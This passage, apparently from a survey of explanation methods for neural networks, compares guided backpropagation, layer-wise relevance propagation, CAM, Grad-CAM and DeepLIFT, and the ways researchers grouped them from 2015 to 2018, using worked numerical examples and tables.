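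Springenberg and colleagues wanted to block negative signals because they come from units that reduce the activation under study. As a result, neither deconvolution nor guided backpropagation can show that an input raises the score by weakening such a unit. In the three-pixel network from the first section, $S = 1 - h_1 + h_2$, where $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - A - B)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3C)$. For a dark strip with A = 0.2, B = 0.3 and C = 0.1, both hidden units are active and the gradient is (1, 1, 3). The signal that reaches $h_1$ is −1, so both methods block it and give (0, 0, 3), although brightening A or B would raise the score by weakening $h_1$.

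*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that guided backpropagation highlights a pixel only if some path leads from it to the output through active ReLUs, with a positive derivative at every step. The paper calls the result a "saliency map", although it isn't the map that Simonyan and colleagues defined. Springenberg and colleagues, who introduced guided backpropagation, called it a variant of the "deconvolution approach" and presented it under the heading "Deconvolution". They also stated that both it and the deconvnet compute "an imputed version" of the gradient rather than the true gradient.

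Guided backpropagation gives noticeably sharper pictures than the other two methods. To compare them fairly, Springenberg and colleagues added max pooling to their trained network, which supplied the missing switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. The researchers suspected that adding pooling after training had put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so they also tried a network trained with pooling. Guided backpropagation still produced cleaner pictures.

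They made these comparisons by eye, but a sharper picture may not be a better explanation. Nie et al. (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet essentially recover part of the input image, regardless of the network's decision. This would explain why these methods' pictures are easier to interpret than a saliency map but change less when the researcher chooses a different class to explain.

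### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues wanted to explain the score itself, not its response to small changes. Their goal was a "pixel-wise decomposition", in which the pixels' scores add up to the network's output:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_d R_d.$$

They call $R_d$ the relevance of pixel $d$. It is positive if the pixel counts as evidence for the class and negative if it counts as evidence against it. They call the coloured picture a heatmap and pictures made from gradients "sensitivity maps".

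In a linear model without a bias, the decomposition is simply each weight times its input, $w_d x_d$. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, which applies the method to recordings of people walking, presents layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as an extension of this idea to non-linear models. LRP starts with the output score as the total relevance, usually taking the score before the softmax, and passes it down one layer at a time. The total should stay the same at every layer:

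$$f(x) = \cdots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \cdots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}.$$

Bach and colleagues call this a conservation law. They define LRP as any procedure that satisfies such constraints, so the name covers a family of rules. They also show that conservation alone doesn't guarantee a sensible explanation. For example, if two features contribute 3 and −1 to a linear score of 2, a rule that divides the score in proportion to the absolute values of the contributions gives them 1.5 and 0.5. These add up to 2, but the second feature appears to support a class that it counts against.

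Their basic rule divides each unit's relevance in proportion to what it received in the forward pass. If $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ is the contribution of lower unit $i$ to upper unit $j$, and $z_j$ is the sum of these contributions plus the bias $b_j$, the lower unit receives

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j.$$

Each lower unit then adds up the relevance it receives from all the units above it. The table shows one layer with no biases, in which three lower units with outputs 2, 1 and 1 feed two upper units, P and Q. The weights are 2, 2 and −1 into P, and 0.5, −1 and 4 into Q. P has a relevance of 10 and Q has 2.

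| Lower unit | Contribution to P | Relevance from P | Contribution to Q | Relevance from Q | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −1 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum | 5 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 12 |

The total relevance is 12 in both the upper and lower layers. Unit 3 has zero relevance because it counts against the class through P and equally in favour of it through Q.

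The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because $z_j$ is then close to zero and the relevances can become enormous. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the size of the denominator:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j.$$

The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

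$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \alpha \, p_{ij} \, R_j + \beta \, n_{ij} \, R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1.$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is lower unit $i$'s share of all the positive contributions to unit $j$, and $n_{ij}$ is its share of all the negative ones. The rules divide P's relevance of 10 differently.

| Rule | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 | 4 | −2 | 10 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 6.67 | 3.33 | −1.67 | 8.33 |
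| Epsilon, ε = 100 | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.10 | 0.48 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | 13.33 | 6.67 | −10 | 10 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 0 | 10 |

The epsilon rule loses some relevance, and nearly all of it when ε is large. The alpha-beta rule keeps the total relevance unchanged in this example, but the user chooses how much weight negative evidence gets. Samek and colleagues used ε = 0.01, ε = 100, and α = 2 with β = −1, so two heatmaps labeled "LRP" may come from very different calculations. Researchers also mix the rules within one network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the epsilon rule to the fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers.

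Biases also receive part of the relevance. Under the basic rule, the lower units together receive only $R_j(1 - b_j/z_j)$. In the original three-pixel strip (A = 1, B = 0.5, C = 0.1), the score of 1.3 is the sum of an output bias of 1 and a contribution of 0.3 from $h_2$. The basic rule therefore gives C a relevance of 0.3 and gives A and B none, while the remaining 1 stays with the bias. Bach and colleagues allow the user to spread this remainder over the units, but the network doesn't determine how. Here, the basic rule's relevances equal each pixel's brightness times its gradient, and later work on LRP showed that this is not a coincidence.

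LRP has no special rule for the ReLU and passes relevance through it unchanged. An inactive unit receives no relevance because it contributed nothing to the layer above. LRP also doesn't require the network to be differentiable, and Bach and colleagues applied it to an older kind of image classifier as well as to neural networks.

They considered a more direct route to a decomposition, a Taylor expansion around a reference image $x_0$ for which the score is exactly zero:

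$$R_d = (x - x_0)_d \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}(x_0).$$

This includes the factor that the saliency map leaves out. A suitable $x_0$ is hard to find. The nearest image with a score of zero can look the same as the original, so the difference between them explains very little. More distant images may not resemble real photographs at all. LRP avoids the problem because it needs no second image.

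### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, took a different approach and redesigned the end of the network to make its decision easier to trace. They removed the fully connected layers and applied global average pooling, which reduces each feature map in the last convolutional layer to a single number. The class score is then a weighted sum of these numbers. If $f_k(u)$ is the response of feature map $k$ at position $u$ and $w_k^c$ is its weight for class $c$, the score, without the constant factor for averaging, is

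$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \Big( \sum_u f_k(u) \Big).$$

Adding over the feature maps first and the positions second gives the same score as a sum over positions, $S_c = \sum_u M_c(u)$, with

$$M_c(u) = \sum_k w_k^c \, f_k(u).$$

Zhou and colleagues call $M_c$ the class activation map (CAM).

Suppose one feature map has a weight of 1 and is 4 in the top left corner, and another has a weight of −1 and is 2 in the bottom right. The class activation map is then 4 in the top left, −2 in the bottom right and zero elsewhere. These values add up to exactly the class score, 2, because Zhou and colleagues set the output bias to zero. The map divides the score among positions in the last convolutional layer, not among pixels, so they enlarge this coarse grid to the size of the photograph to get a heatmap.

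The maps differed clearly between classes. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the rounded upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part. The maps also located objects better than gradient saliency maps did. With five guesses allowed, the localisation error on ImageNet's validation images was 43.0% for maps from a modified GoogLeNet network and 50.6% for gradient saliency maps from the original. However, users had to modify and retrain the network, which usually lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

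Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to retrain. Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, replaces the learned weight of each feature map with an average gradient. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the response of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $y^c$ the class score before the softmax, and $Z$ the number of positions, then

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

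Grad-CAM's backward pass stops at a chosen convolutional layer instead of continuing to the pixels. Because Grad-CAM multiplies gradients by activations, its scores are closer to contributions than to sensitivities, even though the method is named after gradients.

Selvaraju and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as a strict generalisation of CAM, because on a network built for CAM the average gradients match the learned weights. However, Grad-CAM's final ReLU makes its maps different from CAM's. In the example with two feature maps, Grad-CAM keeps the 4 and replaces the −2 with zero, so the scores no longer add up to the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because negative positions probably belong to other classes, and localisation was worse without it.

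They compared the methods using VGG-16, another standard image network. The lower the error, the better the boxes.

| Method | Localisation error, one guess | Localisation error, five guesses | Classification error, one guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 61.1% | 51.5% | 30.4% |
| CAM, on a modified network | 57.2% | 45.1% | 33.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.5% | 46.4% | 30.4% |

Grad-CAM located objects slightly better than CAM when the classifier had one guess at the label and slightly worse when it had five, but it didn't require changing the classifier. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, its maps also closely resembled those from occlusion and took a small fraction of the computation. Guided backpropagation produced almost the same map for the cat as for the dog.

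Selvaraju and colleagues grouped guided backpropagation and deconvolution as "pixel-space gradient visualizations", although neither computes a true gradient. They wanted the fine detail of these pictures, which Grad-CAM's 14-by-14 grid can't provide, so they enlarged the Grad-CAM map and multiplied it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation picture. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, shows the stripes and pointed ears of a "tiger cat" and leaves out the dog in the same photograph. If Nie and Zhang are right, the stripes may appear because they are prominent in that part of the photograph, whether or not the network used them to recognise the cat.

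## The first groupings: Samek and Grün, 2015–2017

By 2015, researchers had several ways to make a heatmap for a deep image network. They compared these methods mainly by eye or by checking how well the heatmaps located objects. Two groups in Germany then classified the methods in nearly opposite ways. Samek and colleagues, most of them in Berlin, treated the gradient, deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as three different kinds of explanation. A year later, Grün and colleagues in Munich put all three in one class.

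### Three kinds of heatmap

All three methods start at the output and pass a signal backward through the network. Samek and colleagues describe each one as a set of rules for pooling, the ReLU and filtering, but distinguish between sensitivity, deconvolution and relevance heatmaps because the scores mean different things.

Samek and colleagues call the class saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues a "sensitivity heatmap". They reserve "salient features" for the features that distinguish a category on average, such as the wheels and handlebar of bicycles. These features can't explain why a network recognises a bicycle whose wheels and handlebar are hidden. Simonyan's saliency map concerns one photograph, so it does not show salient features in this sense.

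| | Sensitivity | Deconvolution | Relevance (LRP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a ReLU, the signal stops if | the unit was inactive | the signal is negative | never |
| Filtering step uses | Weights | Weights | Weights and activations |
| Meaning of a score | Effect of a small change to the pixel | No explicit relation to the output | Pixel's share of the output |
| Negative evidence | Sign lost | Discarded | Kept |
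| Scores add up to the output | No | No | Yes |

In the published 2017 version of the paper, Samek and colleagues illustrate the difference in meaning with a photograph of a scooter. They point out that the gradient can be large on the empty street beside the scooter. They consider this valid if the question is what would increase the score, because a second scooter there would do so. But an empty street is poor evidence that the photograph shows a scooter, so they argue that an explanation of the decision should highlight the scooter itself, as LRP's heatmap does.

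The loss of negative evidence matters when someone asks why an image does not belong to a class. Samek and colleagues used LRP to explain a digit classifier's score for 9 on an image of a 3. The heatmap was blue at the upper left, where a 9 would have a stroke closing its loop, and red at the lower left, where both digits are empty. Deconvolution can't produce this kind of heatmap because it discards negative signals at every ReLU. Sensitivity analysis loses the sign only at the end, when the researcher merges the colour channels by taking the largest absolute derivative or the square root of the sum of squares. Even if the sign were kept, a negative derivative would show only that brightening the pixel would lower the score, not that the pixel as it is counts against the class.

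The last criterion, conservation, requires the relevances of all pixels to add up to the class score, so they have the same unit as the score. A user can then add the relevances over a region and read the total as that region's share of the score. Deconvolution does not normalise its signal from layer to layer, so a few large values can dominate the picture, and no formula connects its scores to the output.

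Samek and colleagues also call sensitivity heatmaps "local", because a derivative describes the network only very close to the current image, and relevance heatmaps "global", because they cover all the features that make up a given car, instead of the details that would make it slightly more or less like a car. Surveys would usually call both kinds local, since each explains a single photograph. In *Tutorial on Interpretable Machine Learning*, Samek and Müller (2017) contrast a "global explanation" with an "individual explanation", which is closer to the usual meaning.

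Samek and colleagues give a technical reason for calling the gradient local. A ReLU either passes the gradient or blocks it, so a tiny change to the image can switch part of the signal on or off. Deconvolution and LRP don't have this switch, and they think this helps both methods capture the whole object. The argument is rather loose, because an abrupt switch affects how much the heatmap changes between two similar images but does not determine whether it covers a whole car or only a headlight.

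### A test that destroys the image

Samek and colleagues wanted to measure heatmap quality without relying on what people expect to see. They warned that a good heatmap need not outline the object. A mask covering all of a handwritten 3, for example, doesn't show what distinguishes it from an 8, and an object's context may matter to the classifier as much as the object itself. This is a fair criticism of the localisation scores used in earlier papers. Samek and colleagues proposed destroying the image piece by piece, starting with the regions the heatmap ranks highest, and recording how quickly the class score falls.

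If $x^{(0)}$ is the original image and $x^{(k)}$ the image after $k$ steps, the measure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \big) \Big\rangle.$$

Here $L$ is the number of steps, and the angle brackets stand for an average over all images. Suppose a score of 10 falls to 6, 4 and 3 when regions are changed in the order given by one heatmap, and to 9, 7 and 3 in the order given by another. The drops are 0, 4, 6 and 7 for the first heatmap, so its AOPC is 17/4, or 4.25. For the second they are 0, 1, 3 and 7, which gives 2.75. Both orders end at the same score, but the important regions come earlier in the first.

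The test used 5,040 images from each of three datasets: ImageNet's ILSVRC2012, which mostly shows objects, and two collections of scenes, MIT Places and SUN397. At each of 100 steps, the researchers replaced a 9-by-9-pixel square with random values, so that a region would count as relevant only if almost any change to it lowered the score. The 100 steps destroyed 15.7% of the image. The researchers repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. For comparison, they also destroyed regions in random order.

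LRP had the largest AOPC on all three datasets, and deconvolution came second. The epsilon rule did slightly better than the alpha-beta rule. Sensitivity heatmaps came last, and on SUN397 their curve fell below the one for random order. Samek and colleagues had no classifier trained on SUN397, so they used the MIT Places classifier on both scene collections. They suggest that because the SUN397 images were unlike its training images, the derivatives may have reflected small variations in the score that training had not smoothed out. On the MIT Places images, the same classifier's sensitivity heatmaps clearly beat random order, at least in the early steps. This fits the explanation, although the paper does not test it separately.

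The methods also differed less from random order on the scene datasets than on ImageNet. Evidence for a street or a kitchen is spread over most of the photograph, so it matters less where the destruction begins.

The researchers compared file sizes as a secondary measure, reasoning that a heatmap with less noise compresses better. LRP's heatmaps averaged 13 to 14 kilobytes as JPEG files, deconvolution's 18 to 20, and the sensitivity heatmaps 22 to 25. This order matches the AOPC ranking, but file size alone is weak evidence because a blank heatmap would compress best.

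All five researchers who wrote the 2015 evaluation also co-wrote the LRP paper by Bach and colleagues. They deny that the test favours LRP, because the test assumes only that a good heatmap ranks relevant regions first and does not assume conservation. They think the set-up slightly disadvantages LRP, because LRP's design assumes that a score of zero means maximum uncertainty, which need not hold for classifiers with many classes. They used other researchers' classifiers without changes and did not tune LRP's parameters.

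The reply about conservation is correct, but it also means that LRP's better AOPC result is no evidence that conservation improves explanations. AOPC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every relevance score would leave it unchanged.

More seriously, the test suits LRP's purpose better than that of sensitivity analysis, which Samek and colleagues acknowledge "targets a slightly different problem". A derivative describes a small change in a particular direction, while the test makes large changes in random directions. Sensitivity analysis also drops the derivative's sign, which puts it at a further disadvantage because a pixel can rank high even if changing it would mostly raise the score. The result is good evidence against using the size of the gradient to find the regions that support a decision, but not against using the gradient to predict the effect of small changes,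 which is what it measures.

How the researcher removes a region also affects the result. Montavon and colleagues, all three of whom had worked on the 2015 evaluation, later advised keeping the altered image as close as possible to realistic data so that the network keeps working reliably. Squares of random colour seem to conflict with that advice.

### From three kinds to two

In 2017, the Berlin group simplified its account to a contrast between sensitivity analysis and LRP. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, present only these two methods for explaining a prediction. In the tutorial slides, Samek and Müller list only the same two under "Explaining decisions". Deconvolution appears later in the slides, as one of the methods in the AOPC comparison.

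The main example in the paper by Samek, Wiegand and Müller is a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. LRP identifies the red comb and wattle as the basis for the classification. Samek and colleagues argue that sensitivity analysis would highlight the flowers, which nobody would give as the reason for calling something a rooster. It would do so because changing those pixels in the right way would reveal more of the rooster and probably raise the score.

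The example is memorable, but it overstates what a gradient can detect. Replacing flowers with feathers is a large, coordinated change to many pixels, while the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes. A large change can affect the score even where the gradient is zero. In the three-pixel strip from the first section, with brightnesses 1, 0.5 and 0.1, blackening pixel A lowers the score by 0.5 although the derivative of the score with respect to A is zero. The argument about the missing feathers doesn't show that the gradient is large on the flowers, because that depends on the network.

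Samek, Wiegand and Müller also describe tests on photographs and text. On photographs, the score of GoogleNet, an image classifier, fell much faster when they used LRP rather than sensitivity analysis to choose the regions to destroy. In a picture of a volcano, the sensitivity heatmap gave high scores to parts of the plain sky, while LRP's followed the shape of the mountain. For text, they used a convolutional network that sorts newsgroup posts by topic. Both methods picked out "sickness", "body" and "discomfort" in a post that the network had classified as medical. LRP also marked "ride", "astronaut" and "Shuttle" as evidence against that topic. The sensitivity scores had no sign, so they could not distinguish evidence for the topic from evidence against it.

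They then deleted the highest-scoring words from 4,154 documents by setting their inputs to zero. Accuracy fell further with LRP's ranking. Deleting words this way may have favoured LRP. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the gradient multiplied by the input as an estimate of how the output would change if the input became zero, and shows that LRP's basic rule produces the same quantity in many networks. To the extent that LRP follows that rule, its scores estimate the effect of this kind of deletion.

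The slides report a smaller gap between the methods on what seems to be an easier dataset. Samek and Müller give scores of 0.722 for LRP, 0.691 for sensitivity and 0.523 for random order. Sensitivity achieved about five-sixths of LRP's improvement over random order, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that sensitivity heatmaps generally show flowers instead of the rooster.

### Explaining a value or a variation

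Montavon and colleagues state the contrast more precisely in their 2017 tutorial. They define sensitivity scores as squared derivatives, whose sum is

$$\sum_i \left( \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \right)^2 = \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2.$$

The sensitivity scores therefore divide up the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the output varies near $x$. In the strip, the squared derivatives are 0, 0 and 9, and the network's output is 1.3. The 9 describes the slope at that point and doesn't show how the output reached 1.3. Adding 100 to the output would leave all three sensitivity scores the same.

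A decomposition divides the output value itself. Montavon and colleagues discuss two ways to obtain one. Simple Taylor decomposition approximates the output by expanding it around a point where it is zero. For a ReLU network without biases, the result is the gradient multiplied by the input. Relevance propagation instead divides the output layer by layer. They compare it to electric current, which splits at each junction without any being lost, and trace the idea to work by Will Landecker and colleagues in 2013, two years before LRP.

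Deconvolution and guided backpropagation also send a signal backward through the layers, but Montavon and colleagues keep them separate because neither method decomposes the output. They compare the methods by two practical properties, pooling and filtering. Pooling, which is unrelated to pooling layers, means adding the scores of several features to get a meaningful total. Filtering means restricting the explanation to what passes through one chosen unit or feature map.

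| Method | Allows pooling | Allows filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | Yes | No |
| Simple Taylor decomposition | Yes | No |
| Relevance propagation | Yes | Yes |
| Deconvolution | No | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | No | Yes |

Pooling can show, for example, how much a network relies on an object and how much on its surroundings. A user adds up the relevance inside a box around the object and compares it with the relevance outside. Users can also pool sensitivity scores, because the squared derivatives have a meaningful total, but the pooled score is a share of the slope. The saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues, which takes the largest absolute derivative in each pixel, has no such total.

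The tutorial defines sensitivity analysis narrowly but still sometimes uses the term in its older, broader sense. In a later passage on chemistry, Montavon and colleagues describe inserting a test charge near a molecule and measuring the effect on the network's output. They call this a variant of sensitivity analysis, although it is a perturbation and uses no derivative. They also call mutating the letters of a DNA sequence "similar" to sensitivity analysis.

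### How different sensitivity and relevance are

Samek and colleagues say that LRP works without gradients. This is true of the procedure, but in a network of ReLUs the basic rule gives exactly the gradient multiplied by the input. Shrikumar and colleagues showed why in 2016. Let unit $i$ feed unit $j$, and $j$ feed the output $k$, with activations $a$ and weights $w$. LRP starts with the relevance $a_k$ at the output and multiplies it by a fraction at each layer. If all the units are active and the biases count in the denominators, the relevance that reaches $i$ along this route is

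$$\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j} \cdot \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{a_k} \cdot a_k = a_i \, w_{ij} \, w_{jk}.$$

The intermediate activations cancel, leaving the value of unit $i$ times the product of the weights. That product is the gradient along the route. Both calculations assign zero to an inactive unit. Ancona and colleagues later proved the same result for networks whose only non-linear functions are ReLUs.

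The epsilon rule with a small ε should stay close to the gradient times the input. One version of LRP in the 2015 test used ε = 0.01, so the test partly compared the size of the gradient with something close to that product. The two quantities differ in an important way, as in the investment example in the first section, but the difference comes from the input value and the sign, and a researcher can get both from an ordinary backward pass.

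*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) applies this result by recommending that relevance be computed as gradient times input, which avoids division and so needs no stabilising ε. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) still has "sensitivity and attribution methods" in its subtitle, but notes that its LRP scores resemble gradient times input.

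The alpha-beta rule behaves differently, and some of the advantages claimed for LRP belong only to rules of this kind. In the published version of their paper, Samek and colleagues attribute desirable properties to LRP, including continuity, which means that nearly identical images should get nearly identical explanations. Montavon and colleagues test continuity on a small ReLU network that returns the larger of two positive inputs. The table gives the scores on either side of the point where the inputs are equal.

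| Inputs | Squared gradient | Basic LRP (gradient × input) | Alpha-beta LRP, α = 1, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 and 1.99 | 1 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 1.005 and 0.995 |
| 1.99 and 2.00 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 2 | 0.995 and 1.005 |

The output is 2 in both rows. The squared gradient and the basic LRP rule assign all the credit to whichever input is slightly larger, so a tiny change in the inputs reverses their explanations. The alpha-beta rule divides the credit almost equally and changes smoothly. Basic LRP therefore belongs with sensitivity analysis on this criterion.

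Biases complicate the claim that LRP explains the output value. In the previous section's example of the three-pixel strip, the basic rule assigns 1 of the score of 1.3 to the bias. The alpha-beta rule, as Montavon and colleagues write it with α = 1 and β = 0, assigns nothing to the bias. All 1.3 then goes to C, although blackening C would lower the score by only 0.3. The relevances still sum to the score, but C's relevance includes 1 that doesn't depend on C.

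Montavon and colleagues' justification for this rule requires biases that are zero or negative, but two biases in the strip's network are positive. They advise users to keep the biases zero or negative during training. This is reasonable for a new network, but it doesn't help explain an existing one, which is the usual purpose of a post hoc method.

### One class for everything that runs backward

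Grün and colleagues organise a larger field, which they call feature visualization. It includes heatmaps for single photographs as well as techniques that synthesise pictures to show what a unit has learned. They define three classes based on both the methods' goals and their algorithms.

Input modification methods treat the network as a black box. They change the input and measure the effect on the output or on an inner layer. Occlusion is the main example. Deconvolutional methods use the network's structure to trace an activation back to the pixels, working out layer by layer how much each unit contributed. Input reconstruction methods produce an image that excites a chosen unit or reproduces the activations of a given photograph.

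Only the first two classes contain feature-importance explanations, because a reconstructed image is not a set of scores. The separation between these two classes has lasted well. It divides methods that need only inputs and outputs from methods that need the weights, and it resembles the distinction ecologists drew in 2003 between perturbation and derivatives.

The deconvolutional class is harder to defend. It contains the deconvnet, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, LRP and class activation maps. Grün and colleagues argue that these methods differ mainly in how they pass values through ReLU and convolutional layers. Their software library, FeatureVis, is organised the same way, which is sensible for code. It offers three rules for the ReLU (gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation) and two for convolutional layers (ordinary backpropagation and LRP).

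But the definition of the class mentions contributions, and not every member calculates them. Their reasons for including each method vary in strength:

- **Plain gradient.** Grün and colleagues call it a variation of the deconvnet approach. The backward passes are indeed almost identical, but the gradient is a rate of change and not a contribution.
- **Guided backpropagation.** It belongs with the deconvnet by descent and by algorithm, but its signal is an altered gradient and also falls short of being a contribution.
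- **LRP.** This method fits the definition best, since it calculates at each layer how much every lower unit contributed. Bach and colleagues did not derive it from the deconvnet, and Grün and colleagues say that they found the similarity only after careful analysis.
- **Class activation maps.** The scores are contributions to the class score, but the method stops at the last convolutional layer and enlarges the result. It never works its way down to the input, as the definition requires.

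The name of the class makes this worse, because the deconvnet doesn't perform a true deconvolution (see the previous section), and Grün and colleagues extend its name to methods that were never presented as deconvolution. Simonyan and colleagues had instead treated gradient-based visualisation as the more general technique and the deconvnet as nearly a special case of it. In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues also described the deconvnet and guided backpropagation as variants of the gradient. So within three years, the same group of methods could be named after either the deconvnet or the gradient, depending on which a writer considered the original.

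The table shows where the main methods fall in the three groupings.

| Method | Samek and colleagues, 2015 | Grün and colleagues, 2016 | Montavon and colleagues, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency map | Sensitivity | Deconvolutional | Sensitivity analysis |
| Deconvnet | Deconvolution | Deconvolutional | Backward mapping, no decomposition |
| Guided backpropagation | Not included | Deconvolutional | Backward mapping, no decomposition |
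| LRP | Relevance | Deconvolutional | Decomposition |
| Class activation map | Not included | Deconvolutional | Not included |
| Occlusion | Not included | Input modification | Not included |
| Activation maximization | Not included | Input reconstruction | Interpretation of a class, not an explanation |

Grün and colleagues also disagree with the Berlin group about which method works best. They judged from two example images that guided backpropagation gives the sharpest pictures of the features important for classification. The AOPC test had not included guided backpropagation, and Grün and colleagues did not measure how the network responded to removing the highlighted regions, so neither paper contradicts the other's evidence.

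### One paper in two classes

Grün puts the two techniques from the 2013 paper by Simonyan and colleagues in different groups. The saliency map is grouped with deconvolutional methods, and the technique that produces a picture of a whole class is grouped with input reconstruction methods. Both techniques begin with the derivative of a class score with respect to the pixels.

To make a saliency map, the researcher computes this derivative once for a real photograph and displays its absolute values. To picture a class, the researcher uses activation maximization, described in the first section. They start from an all-zero image instead of a photograph, change it over many steps by following the derivative, and display the resulting image.

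Simonyan and colleagues describe both techniques as gradient-based, and a taxonomy based only on the mathematics would group them together. Grün and colleagues separate them because the techniques have different goals and use the gradient differently. Separating them is better for a reader who wants to know what a picture means, and Montavon and colleagues similarly distinguish interpreting a class from explaining a decision. The 2013 deconvnet paper also falls into two classes, because it introduced occlusion as well.

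However, Grün and colleagues apply their two standards unevenly. They separate Simonyan's techniques by purpose, although these use the same derivative. Yet they group the gradient with LRP because both use a backward pass, even though the gradient measures a rate of change and LRP a share of the score, a difference that Samek and colleagues considered decisive.

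## Attribution defined by axioms, and Ancona's gradient-based family, 2016–2018

Samek et al. and Grün et al. classified methods that already existed. From 2016, several groups instead began by specifying properties that the scores ought to have, such as adding up to a known total, and then looked for methods with those properties. Their work gave "attribution" a strict sense. It also led to a new classification by Ancona et al., who showed that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and three other methods share most of their calculation.

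### Attribution relative to a baseline

For a network $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution as a vector

$$A_F(x, x') = (a_1, \ldots, a_n),$$

where $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to the prediction $F(x)$. The baseline is part of the definition, so every score is a comparison with something. Other writers use the word more loosely. Ancona and colleagues give "relevance" and "contribution" as other names for an attribution value, and they call the saliency map an attribution method although it has no baseline.

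The simplest candidate is gradient times input, which multiplies each feature by its derivative:

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}.$$

Shrikumar and colleagues proposed gradient × input in 2016 as an improvement on saliency maps. Sundararajan and colleagues compare it to the way people debug linear models, by looking at each coefficient multiplied by its feature value. In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the coefficients. The formula has an implicit baseline of zero, because multiplying by $x_i$ is the same as multiplying by $x_i - 0$.

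Gradient times input fails where the output has levelled off. For example, the one-feature network from the first section, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, has a derivative of 0 at $x = 2$. Both the gradient and gradient times input therefore give $x$ a score of 0, even though the output rises from 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 2$.

Occlusion handles this input correctly. Setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so $x$ gets a score of 1. But occlusion fails when either of two features is enough to keep the output high. If pixels A and B of the three-pixel strip are both white, blackening either one leaves the output unchanged, so both get a score of 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network of this kind to argue that neither gradients nor single-feature perturbations are enough.

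### DeepLIFT

Their alternative is DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures), which Shrikumar and colleagues had first described in the 2016 paper. It runs the network on the actual input and on a baseline, which they call the reference, and records how much the value of every unit differs between the two runs. If the output differs by $\Delta t$, the contributions $C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t}$ of the units in a lower layer have to satisfy

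$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t.$$

DeepLIFT computes these contributions with multipliers. A unit's multiplier is its contribution divided by its own difference, $m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = C_{\Delta x \Delta t} / \Delta x$. It resembles a partial derivative, but over a finite step instead of an infinitely small one. Multipliers also obey a chain rule,

$$m_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \sum_j m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y_j} \, m_{\Delta y_j \Delta t},$$

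so a single backward pass is enough to find them all. At a weighted sum, the multipliers are the weights. At a ReLU or another non-linear function, the Rescale rule divides the change in the function's output by the change in its input.

In the one-feature example, the ReLU's input is 1 at the baseline and −1 at $x = 2$, while its output falls from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore the change in output, −1, divided by the change in input, −2, which gives 0.5. The path from $x$ to the output also includes two weights of −1, whose product is 1. The contribution of $x$ is therefore 0.5 times its difference from the baseline, 2, which equals 1.

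DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in contribution scores. Suppose a unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$. When $x$ is 9.9, gradient times input assigns zero to both $x$ and the bias, but when $x$ is 10.1, it assigns 10.1 to $x$ and −10 to the bias. With a reference of 0, DeepLIFT assigns $x$ a contribution of 0.1 at 10.1, which is the unit's whole output.

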